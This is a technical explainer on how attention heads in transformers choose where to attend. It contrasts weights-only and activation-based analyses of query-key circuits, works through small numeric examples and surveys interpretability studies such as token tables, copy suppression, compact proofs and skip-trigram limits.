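# Data-independent and data-dependent analysis of query-key circuits in transformers

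## How an attention head decides where to look

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Most later language models kept only the half of the design that produces text from left to right. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. To predict well, it must move information from earlier positions to later ones, which it does through attention heads. Each layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original design).

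An attention head determines which earlier positions to read from by comparing vectors called queries and keys. A single matrix defines this comparison. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study this matrix in two ways. Some analyze it directly, without running the model. Others run the model on text and work out which parts of the matrix produced the attention they observe. The two approaches answer somewhat different questions, and understanding why requires the arithmetic of a single head.

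### From vectors to attention

At each token position the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token during training. Every layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. The number of entries in the vector, d_model, may be in the hundreds for small models and can be in the tens of thousands for large ones.

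A head has two weight matrices for the comparison, W_Q and W_K, each with d_head rows and d_model columns. The head dimension d_head is much the smaller number, often 64 or 128. Let x_q be the residual-stream vector at the position that gathers information and x_k the vector at a position that the head might read from. The head computes a query, W_Q x_q, and a key, W_K x_k, and takes their dot product: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Written out, the two weight matrices meet in the middle:

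score = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

This number is the attention score, and W_QK is the QK matrix. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. If x_k is the sum of two vectors, its score is the sum of their individual scores. Swapping which token is the query and which is the key can change the score.

Vaswani and colleagues also divide every score by the square root of d_head. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so with a head dimension of 64 a typical score without the divisor would have a magnitude of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push the softmax into regions where the gradients used in training almost vanish. The divisor is the same for every pair of positions, so one can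 absorb it into the weights, and Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their formulas.

A model that predicts the next token must not read ahead. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into shares:

share of position k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score of j) over all visible positions j

The visible positions are the query position and all positions before it. The shares are positive and add up to 1, and together they form the attention pattern. Because they all have the same denominator, each position's share depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own.

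The OV circuit determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. Two further matrices, W_V and W_O, turn the vector at each position into an output, and the head adds the average of these outputs, weighted by the attention pattern, to the residual stream at the query position. Elhage and colleagues treat the OV circuit as separable from the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends and consists of the QK matrix and whatever supplies its inputs.

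### Why researchers study the product

A model stores W_Q and W_K rather than their combined matrix, W_QK. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying them out would be a very inefficient way to run the model. But neither W_Q nor W_K has a fixed meaning, which is a problem for studying them directly.

Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns. Replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by M^(-T) W_K, where M^(-T) is the inverse of the transpose of M. Then

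(M W_Q)^T (M^(-T) W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^(-T) W_K = W_Q^T W_K

Multiplying a head's queries by an invertible matrix M, and changing its keys to compensate, leaves every score the same on every possible input, though the queries and keys may look entirely different. Suppose that a head with d_head = 2 produces perpendicular queries, (1,0) and (0,1), for two tokens. If M has the rows (1,1) and (0,1), the queries become (1,0) and (1,1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the model computes exactly what it computed before. The original right angle is therefore not evidence that the head treats the two tokens as unrelated. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles and lengths measured among queries or among keys are not properties of the model's function. This argument doesn't apply to angles measured in the residual stream, which the change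 leaves as it was. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that single entries of a query or key are not worth inspecting, because nothing in the architecture ties them to anything in particular.

For plain attention, W_QK has no further freedom of this sort. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about two attention layers that compute the same function. The theorem assumes that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads within a layer share a QK matrix, which holds for all but a negligible set of possible weights. Under those assumptions, the layers can differ only in the order of their heads, in changes by an M as above, and in the corresponding changes to W_V and W_O. These differences can reorder the QK matrices but not change them. Two layers that behave identically on every input must therefore have the same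 set of QK matrices, which is a good reason to study that matrix.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) count the redundant directions in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, considering only changes M that are rotations. They find 580,608 across the query-key and value-output pairs, about half a per cent of the parameters. Moving along these directions does not change the output, but it does affect how training proceeds. The particular W_Q in a trained model therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of its training.

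Real architectures complicate the picture without overturning it:

- In grouped-query attention several query heads share one key head, so any rescaling has to suit the whole group. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this restricts the freedom and does not remove it.
- Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, allows only a smaller family of matrices M, as Tran and colleagues prove.
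- Some models add constant vectors, called biases, to queries and keys, and these have to change along with the weights. Silverstein and colleagues name Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek among the model families whose heads have none.

The QK matrix has d_model rows and columns, but its rank is at most d_head, because every score is computed from a query and a key of that length. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that, as a result, not every square matrix of the right size can occur as a QK matrix. In the original transformer, d_model was 512 and d_head was 64, so a QK matrix has 262,144 entries but is the product of two factors with only 65,536 entries in total. On the query side, a subspace of at least 448 of the 512 dimensions contributes nothing to the score. If x_q lies wholly within that subspace, the query is zero, and so is its score with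 every key. The same holds on the key side, generally for a different subspace. A head therefore compares an at most 64-dimensional part of one vector with an at most 64-dimensional part of another, and the rest of the residual stream has no effect on where it attends.

### Features

The individual entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning, so researchers need other units to describe what information those slices hold. A common working assumption is that certain directions in the residual stream, called features, each represent one property of the text, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". A residual-stream vector is then roughly a constant vector plus a sum of features, each multiplied by a number for how strongly it is present: x = b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + ... + error. Yao and colleagues describe this additive picture as one of several distinct claims called the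 "linear representation hypothesis", and it may not hold for a given model. To find the features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and approximates each vector as a sum of only a few of them. Because attention scores are bilinear, writing the query-side and key-side vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs, with one feature from each side.

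### Two kinds of analysis, and what lies between them

A data-independent (static) analysis uses only the model's weights, without running the model on any input. A data-dependent (dynamic) analysis uses activations, the vectors the model computes as it runs, from particular inputs or a whole dataset. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms for its own two measures of the QK circuit. In practice, the terms mark the ends of a scale, so it helps to check exactly what information a given method uses.

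A fully data-independent analysis uses only the model's weights. Elhage and colleagues take the QK matrix of a first-layer head and multiply it on both sides by the token embedding matrix, W_E. The result, W_E^T W_QK W_E, contains a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

Bushnaq and colleagues analyze the weights with a little help from data. They split W_Q and W_K into simple rank-one pieces, which they call parameter subcomponents, and measure how strongly a query-side piece and a key-side piece interact. The weights determine the size of this interaction but not whether it usually raises or lowers the attention score, because the activation along each piece can be positive or negative. So they "cheat slightly", in their words, by using the sign of each piece's average activation on the tokens where that piece matters. They still call the measure static, which seems fair, though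 the signs might not hold on very different text. The pieces themselves also depend on data because, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, they are learned by training on text.

The next methods combine the weights with the activations of a single input. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break the vectors at one query position and one key position into features, and list what each pair of features contributes to the score. With the constant and error terms included, the contributions add up to that score. The dynamic measure of Bushnaq and colleagues does the same with subcomponents in place of features. The results are far more specific than anything the weights could give alone, but they apply only to that one input.

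The most data-dependent methods use only the observed attention, and need the weights only to run the model. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues examined the attention patterns of their own model and noted that many heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the attention that each head in their model gives to the immediately preceding token, once over random tokens and once over ordinary text, and identified one head as the clearest "previous token head". These observations show where a head attended on the inputs tested, but not which property of the tokens caused it to attend there.

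To intervene is to change an activation or a weight and see whether the model's behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Researchers can do this after any of the analyses above, so intervention has no place of its own on this scale. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected, largely from their static measure, that one query subcomponent was responsible for attention to recent tokens. When they removed it, that attention fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it strongly. Kamath and colleagues started instead from one prompt about an "Aunt Sally", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes with the right name. When they removed a single kind of feature from the key side of selected heads, the model switched to generic aunt names.

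### A head small enough to work by hand

Consider a model with one attention head, d_model = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and Q. The model has no position information, the residual stream at each position is the token's embedding, and the head does not scale its scores. Let W_QK have the rows (0,1) and (0,0). For a query token with vector (a,b) and a key token with vector (c,d), the score x_q^T W_QK x_k is then ad, the first entry of the query vector times the second entry of the key vector.

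The token Q has the vector (1,0), so its score with any key is that key's second entry. The third column of the table depends only on the weights and the embeddings, while the fourth also depends on a text, here the two-token input "B Q" with Q as the query.

| Key token | Vector | Score with Q as the query | Share of attention on the input "B Q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,4) | 4 | not in the text |
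| B | (0,2) | 2 | 88% |
| C | (3,0) | 0 | not in the text |
| Q | (1,0) | 0 | 12% |

The shares come from the softmax: exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, and 7.39 divided by 8.39 is 0.88.

This example also illustrates the general properties of the QK matrix. The matrix has rank 1, so a head dimension of 1 is enough to produce it, for instance with W_Q = (1,0) and W_K = (0,1). Multiplying W_Q by 5 and dividing W_K by 5 raises the query for Q from 1 to 5 and lowers the key for B from 2 to 0.4, but their product is still 2. Token C lies entirely in the direction that W_K maps to 0, so it would score 0 even if its vector were (300,0). The scores in the table apply in only one direction. With A as the query, every score is 0 because the first entry of A is 0.

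The weights and embeddings alone determine all the scores in the third column, which rank A first, then B, with C and Q tied for last. They also determine that whenever Q can attend to one B and to itself, B gets exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much attention as Q. The figure of 88 per cent also depends on the text, which here contained a B and no A, so A's score, the largest in the table, had no effect.

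The example also favours data-independent analysis because its vectors are the embeddings themselves. In most layers of a trained model, earlier layers have already added to the vectors, a normalisation step rescales them, and position also affects the score, so even the third column would be uncertain without an input text.

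## Reading attention preferences from the weights as tables of tokens

In the four-token model, one matrix product gave the score of every possible pair of tokens. The same product works for any head whose inputs are token embeddings, and in a language model it gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. This is the oldest data-independent method. Elhage and colleagues developed it in 2021 on small transformers without MLP layers, the layers that process each position separately between attention layers. They also left biases and normalisation out of the equations.

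### From one layer to a sum of paths

Their simplest model with attention has one layer. After that layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at each position into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

Let x_q be the embedding of the current token, x_j the embedding of the token at a visible position j, and W_OV the product W_O W_V. After the attention layer, the residual stream at the current position is

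x_q + sum over heads h and positions j of (share of j in head h) × W_OV x_j

where each head has its own W_OV. Multiplying by W_U gives the logits, and the multiplication distributes over the sum:

logits = W_U x_q + sum over heads h and positions j of (share of j in head h) × W_U W_OV x_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term represents one path from an input token to the output. The term W_U x_q is the direct path, which bypasses attention. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term represents a path through exactly one head.

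Each head has two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The token table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, contains the attention scores, with query tokens as rows and key tokens as columns. The row for "in" lists its score with every token that might appear earlier in the text. If that row has a 5 for "keep" and a 2 for "the", then, ignoring position, the head attends from "in" to a "keep" exp(3), or about 20, times as much as to a "the" whenever both are visible. The other table, W_U W_OV W_E, contains the head's effects on the output. Its column for "keep" shows how much full attention to "keep" would raise or lower the logit of each possible next token.

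A thought experiment shows why it makes sense to read the two tables separately. Suppose we run the model once and record the attention patterns, which depend only on the QK side. If we then run it again with those patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, with coefficients given by the OV tables.

### Skip-trigrams

Together, the two tables relate three tokens: a source token A earlier in the text, the current token B, and a possible next token C. If B's row in the token table has a high score for A, and A's column in the OV table has a high value for C, the head makes C more likely after B when A appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A ... B C" a skip-trigram and looked for skip-trigrams by searching the tables for their largest entries.

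Elhage and colleagues found mostly copying. In most heads, the OV table raised the probability of whichever token the head attended to, while the token table gave high scores to tokens that could plausibly come next. The model therefore tended to repeat earlier words, but only where they would fit. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, as measured by a statistic based on the eigenvalues of their OV tables. The researchers consider the statistic strong evidence, but not proof, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

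Some of the copying made sense only given how the tokenizer splits text. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word, so " Ralph" may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" followed by "alph". Some heads partly specialised in this case. With "R" as the query, they attended to an earlier " Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph". Other skip-trigrams depended on knowledge of the world. After an earlier "Israel", a "K" made "nes" more likely, the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

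The tables also revealed mistakes that the model could hardly avoid. A skip-trigram "A ... B C" relates three tokens, but a head stores it as two separate relations, one between A and B and the other between A and C. For one head to support both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", "in" and "at" must each attend to "keep", and the OV column for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". Suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention share of 0.6, "at" gives it 0.5, and the OV column has a 2 for both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 1.2 to the logits of both words after "keep ... in", and 1.0 to both after "keep ... at". Because the OV column doesn't depend on which token attends to "keep", the head necessarily makes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely too.

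Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their models. Other parts of the model can still keep "in bay" improbable. For instance, the direct path can make "bay" less likely after every "in". They did not measure how much the errors worsen the model's predictions. Still, the errors are a good example of what a weights-only method can reveal, because they follow from the form of the computation and one can predict them before seeing any text in which they occur.

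### Billions of entries

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. A layer with 12 heads has 24 such tables, or about 60 billion entries. The rank of a token table is at most d_head, so with a head dimension of 64 it is enough to store one query and one key for each token, about 6.4 million numbers per table, and compute entries when needed. The tables are harder to read than to store. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, in that no part of the algorithm is mysterious but there is too much of it for anyone to hold in mind.

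Searching for the largest entries gets around this, but the results depend on how the rows are normalised. Adding the same number to every entry in a row leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so a high score in one row need not mean more attention than a lower score in another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that scores are not comparable between query tokens and that they know of no clearly right way to normalise them. Yet their published examples compare rows by fixing a source token and listing the query tokens with the highest scores for it. The examples are convincing as language, but their order is not a reliable guide to the strength of attention. Each token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens in the context, so even a complete list of skip-trigrams would not fully describe the model.

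### Token tables for deeper models

The path expansion gives such a simple table only because a first-layer head receives bare embeddings. In later layers, the residual stream also contains what earlier layers have added. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed using token tables there anyway. They wanted a method that needs no forward pass (a run of the model on an input) because running large models takes a lot of compute and conclusions from one set of inputs may not hold for others.

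Their argument starts from the logit lens, a technique that multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there, and reads off the tokens with the highest values. In GPT-2 the unembedding is simply the transpose of W_E, so a vector x becomes W_E^T x, with one number per token. Let R be a matrix that undoes this step, so that R W_E^T x = x for every x. Then

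score = x_q^T W_QK x_k = (W_E^T x_q)^T (R^T W_QK R) (W_E^T x_k)

The middle matrix, R^T W_QK R, has a row and a column for every token and applies to any residual-stream vector in any layer. If the logit lens meaningfully describes the two vectors, this matrix should describe how pairs of tokens interact.

The algebra so far is exact, but in practice Dar and colleagues replace R with W_E, which does not exactly undo the projection, and arrive back at W_E^T W_QK W_E. They do this because an analyst can read only the top few dozen of a vector's 50,000 entries, and those entries represented the whole vector poorly with an exact inverse but reasonably well with W_E. The token table of a deep head is therefore an approximation, and its usefulness has to be tested empirically.

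Dar and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence, mostly from GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and 384 heads. Not all of it bears on queries and keys:

- They read the top token pairs of some heads. The OV tables showed recognisable themes such as geography, gender, spelling and parts of words, and they did the same analysis for QK matrices. They chose the heads by hand, so the examples show that some heads are readable, not how many.
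- They ran the model on 60 film reviews and checked whether the most active weight vectors in a layer shared top tokens with that layer's output. The overlap was higher than with an output drawn at random. This test covered MLP weights and the value and output weights of the heads, but left out W_Q and W_K.
- They trained the top three layers of a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and projected the changes in the weights into the vocabulary. Words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up often, and this time the pattern did appear in W_Q and W_K.
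- They compared two copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed in their random starting weights. After projection, weight vectors from a given layer of one copy, including those of the key weights, correlated best with the same layer of the other. Without projection the matching looked random.

They also used the vocabulary to pass hidden states from one GPT-2 model to the last layers of another. In 3 of 11 attempts, the combined model classified reviews with about 70 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent by chance. This experiment tests whether the vocabulary can serve as a common representation for residual-stream vectors, and has little to do with attention scores. For the QK matrix, the evidence indicates that W_Q and W_K contain information expressible in tokens, but does not establish that a high entry in a deep head's token table predicts high attention on real text.

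Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, instead examined queries and keys computed from actual inputs. The score can also be written as the dot product of W_QK^T x_q with x_k. The vector W_QK^T x_q is in the residual stream space and points in the direction x_k should have to score highly with that query. Projecting it into the vocabulary gives a list of tokens. The corresponding key-side vector is W_QK x_k. Katz and Belinkov collected queries, keys and values from GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and measured how many of the top 50 tokens the projections shared. They found almost no overlap between a query, a key and the key's corresponding value, with or without the QK matrix, though they had expected some. The same test on the OV side had shown clear overlap.

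They suggest two explanations. Queries and keys may occupy a separate space, since the model never adds them to the residual stream. Alternatively, heads may have learned to link different ideas, for example by pairing a key about sport with a value about the weather.

The second explanation fits skip-trigrams well. If "in" attends to "keep", the query-side list for "in" should contain "keep", and the key-side list for "keep" should contain "in". Such a head would show no overlap even if its token table were accurate, so the result counts more against the idea that heads match similar tokens than against token tables.

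### Choosing better inputs for one head

Each side of a token table can use any list with one vector per token, not just the embeddings. The right list depends on what the head receives. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used this freedom in *Copy Suppression* to explain L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero) of GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter model.

After "All's fair in love and", the layers before L10H7 predict a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. If this account is right, the query should contain the token the model is about to predict, and the key should contain the token at the earlier position.

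They therefore used each token's unembedding vector as the query, because this is the direction that raises the token's logit. For the key, they used the first MLP layer's output when given only that token's embedding, so both the queries and the keys come from the weights alone. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small relies on this MLP output more than on the embedding itself. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

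Each diagonal entry in the resulting table is the score between the prediction of a token and an earlier occurrence of the same token. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was the largest of the roughly 50,000 in its row. The OV table showed that, for 84.70 per cent of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits fell most.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so L10H7 might merely match similar vectors, whatever they represent. To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the table with first-MLP outputs on both sides, and the diagonal entries ranked far lower in their rows. A head known to attend to earlier copies of the current token showed the opposite pattern. L10H7 therefore responds specifically to predicted tokens.

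The table explains less well how strongly the head attends to tokens in real text. McDougall and colleagues took cases where L10H7 mattered most and kept only the part of the key-side input along the first-MLP output. Attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Keeping only the unembedding direction on the query side also reduced attention in many cases, so something else in the query matters, but they say they do not know what it represents. They acknowledge that the idealised inputs do not fully reproduce how the head behaves.

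Their best-known figure, that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's output, relies on predictions taken from the running model. They kept only the part of the head's effect that lowered the logits of tokens the model was already predicting strongly, and compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether. When they instead recomputed attention from the unembedding directions alone, they recovered only 25 per cent. Adding related words, such as plurals, and fitting a scale and a constant for every token raised this to 61 per cent. The table correctly shows what the head responds to, but gives a much rougher idea of how strongly.

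The table can also help find similar heads. Computing it for every head in GPT-2 Medium identified two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right answer in a name-completion task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended such searches to 20 operations in six models using the OV matrix, and left the QK matrix for later work. Kamath and colleagues (2025) used features instead of tokens as the table's entries.

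### From tables to proofs

If a model is small enough, researchers can go beyond interpreting it and prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

With 64 tokens, the token table has only 4,096 entries. All its rows are nearly the same, and the scores rise steadily with the size of the key token. Singular value decomposition splits the table into rank-one pieces of decreasing strength, and the first piece is about 620 times as strong as the second. An increase of 1 in the key token raises the scaled score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The OV table mostly copies whatever the head attends to.

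A proof has to cover close cases such as the list 40, 39, 39, 39. The single 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 39s share the other 47 per cent, so the model should answer 40, but by a narrow margin.

Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on each model's accuracy. The most direct proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible lists. A shorter one uses the separation into tables. If the model is right on every related list that contains only the maximum, the last token and at most one other value, it is also right on the list that mixes those other values, so checking combinations of three tokens is enough. Still shorter proofs don't check these combinations and instead use facts such as that the query token hardly matters. If a proof leaves part of the model unexplained, its bound must allow for the worst case in that part.

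| What the proof checks | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three tokens | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two tokens, with worst-case assumptions | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Checking three-token combinations reduced the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the provable accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next simplification reduced the work by only a further factor of 16 and lowered the provable accuracy by 25 points. Cruder variants guaranteed an accuracy of 28 to 35 per cent, and a few guaranteed almost none. The models' actual accuracy was the same in every case.

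Testing a few thousand random lists would estimate average accuracy more closely than most of these proofs, but with some chance of error. A proof covers every list, including kinds that a sample might miss, though it guarantees only the average accuracy, not the answer to any particular list. The tightness of the guarantee also measures how well the interpretation behind the proof describes the model. When proofs treated the token table as a single rank-one piece, their guarantees were generally tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank one.

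The method ran into its main obstacle when Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the embedding, query and key matrices one by one instead of simplifying their product. Each approximation had a small error, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the token table's error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that the same problem will often arise in larger networks, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

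## Why a table of scores does not settle where a head attends

What a head copies depends on its attention shares, and each share depends on all the scores in the context, not just on one entry of a token table. In the four-token model, the query Q has a score of 4 with A, 2 with B, and 0 with both C and itself. B's share of attention in three different texts is as follows:

| Text, with Q as the query | Score of B | Sum of the exponentials | Share of B |
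|---|---|---|---|
| "B Q" | 2 | 7.4 + 1 = 8.4 | 88% |
| "A B Q" | 2 | 54.6 + 7.4 + 1 = 63.0 | 12% |
| 49 C tokens, then "B Q" | 2 | 49 + 7.4 + 1 = 57.4 | 13% |

B's score is the same in every text. In "A B Q", one token with a higher score takes 87 per cent of the attention. In the last text, no token has a higher score than B, but the 49 C tokens together take 85 per cent. A token with a score of 0 still receives some attention, because exp(0) is 1, and a long text can contain many such tokens. B would need a score of about 5.9 to get back to 88 per cent in that text.

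The scores determine the ratio between any two tokens' shares of attention. A gets about 7.4 times as much attention as B in every text that contains one of each. But the actual shares also depend on which tokens the text contains and how many of each.

Running the model on a text supplies that information, but positions still compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues point out that splitting a score into contributions from features therefore does not directly explain the attention pattern. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to another. They can compute the contributions at every position, including the negative ones, but they have to search by hand for those that lowered a competing position's score.

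### What the softmax ignores

Adding a number c to every score in a row does not change the attention weights, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of each weight by exp(c). Any part of the score that is equal for all keys therefore has no effect on attention.

Biases are a good example. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the score becomes

(W_Q x_q + b_Q)^T (W_K x_k + b_K) = x_q^T W_QK x_k + (W_Q x_q)^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_k + b_Q^T b_K

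Neither of the terms with b_K contains x_k, so they are the same for every key and cancel in the softmax. Setting the key bias to zero would not change any attention pattern, except with rotary position embedding, which rotates the key bias by a different angle at each position. The term b_Q^T W_K x_k varies from key to key but does not depend on the query token, so it adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each key's score.

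Elhage and colleagues justified leaving biases out partly by arguing that in attention-only models they mostly amount to constants added to the logits. That is true of the value bias, because the attention shares sum to 1 and the head therefore adds the same vector wherever it attends. But the query bias changes where the head attends. In a model with a query bias, a token table built from W_QK alone omits a preference that applies to every query.

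The same algebra covers constant vectors in the residual stream. Suppose every key-side vector is the sum of a common vector m and a part specific to its position. The term x_q^T W_QK m is then equal for all keys, so it cancels in the softmax, however large it is. A constant on the query side does not cancel. Kamath and colleagues found that such constants affected attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some heads had a general tendency to attend to name tokens, and others to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This second tendency became stronger when the context required an answer.

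The same cancellation makes scores in different rows of a token table incomparable. Suppose one query token has scores of 10, 10 and 10 with the three visible tokens, and another has scores of 3, 0 and 0. Each 10 gives 33 per cent of the attention, while the 3 gives 91 per cent. Scores from two different heads are not comparable either, because their rows belong to different tables.

Any common scale for the rows depends on a decision about what kind of text the head will process. Subtracting the logarithm of the softmax denominator from each score gives the logarithm of a share of attention, but the denominator depends on the text. In the three texts above, it was 8.4, 63.0 and 57.4. Subtracting each row's average requires only the weights, but a plain average over the vocabulary treats a token that hardly ever occurs as if it were as common as "the".

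Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the attention pattern, although adding a constant to them does not. If the scores in "B Q" doubled, B's share would rise from 88 to 98 per cent.

### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

Competition makes attention harder to predict, and it also lets a head compute things that no list of skip-trigrams can express. Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) and skip-trigrams, but noted in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens. Shlegeris (2023) argued in an Alignment Forum post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, that the description is false if read as a mathematical claim.

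His counterexample is a language with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three characters and has to predict the last, which is T after "AC" or "BD" and F after "AD" or "BC". Given only the first character, or only the second, T and F are equally likely.

Suppose that a model consists only of bigrams and skip-trigrams. The current token is always Q, so the logit of T minus the logit of F must be a sum of three numbers: a constant k for Q, a number f for the first character, and a number g for the second. To get all four strings right, the model needs

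- k + f(A) + g(C) > 0 and k + f(B) + g(D) > 0, so that it predicts T
- k + f(A) + g(D) < 0 and k + f(B) + g(C) < 0, so that it predicts F

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that 2k + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) is positive. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of numbers can satisfy both lines. Shlegeris reaches this result by noting that the task is exclusive or (XOR), the standard example of a function that logistic regression cannot learn. The proof holds even if skip-trigrams can depend on the position of the earlier token.

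A one-layer transformer with two heads solves the task with these scores for the query Q:

| Token | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On "ACQ", head 1 attends to C because A and Q have far lower scores, and it raises T. Head 2 attends to A and adds nothing, so the model predicts T. On "BCQ", head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F. In each head, one of the two possible first characters draws attention away from C, so the head adds nothing. The enormous scores are only for clarity. With scores of plus and minus 10, C would still get 99.99 per cent of head 1's attention after an A and less than 0.01 per cent after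 a B.

Someone searching these tables for skip-trigrams would find the largest score in head 1 at B, which has no effect on the output. They would also find contradictory skip-trigrams for C, with "C ... Q T" in head 1 and "C ... Q F" in head 2. Both are real, but only one operates at a time, depending on the first character. With the same score of 0, C receives nearly all of the attention in one text and nearly none in another.

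Shlegeris claims that for skip-patterns of any fixed length, some one-layer transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary computes a function that no ensemble of those patterns can express. He adds that a single head is enough to go beyond skip-patterns, and that he used two heads because XOR makes a clean example.

### How well skip-trigrams describe trained models

The proof concerns what a one-layer transformer can compute, but whether training produces such models is an empirical question. Shlegeris guessed that his two-head solution would be easy to learn, and a later experiment provides some support for this.

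*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model with two heads. Each input contains two signal tokens, which are numbers from 1 to 4, and ends in 0. The right output depends on which two signal tokens are present, not on their order. Each head learned a strict priority order. One head attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head learned the reverse order.

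These preferences carry information about tokens that a head does not attend to. On an input with a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so the input cannot contain a 2, and the head raises only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises only the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise. A head's output after attending to a token reflects its scores for other tokens, so one cannot explain its OV table without its QK table.

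The model did not have to exploit competition to solve the task, because a single head with a head dimension of at least 4 could also learn it. With a head dimension below 3, some two-head models split their attention between the tokens in ways that were harder to interpret. The experiment therefore shows that training can exploit competition even when a simpler solution exists, although it used a very small model and an artificial task.

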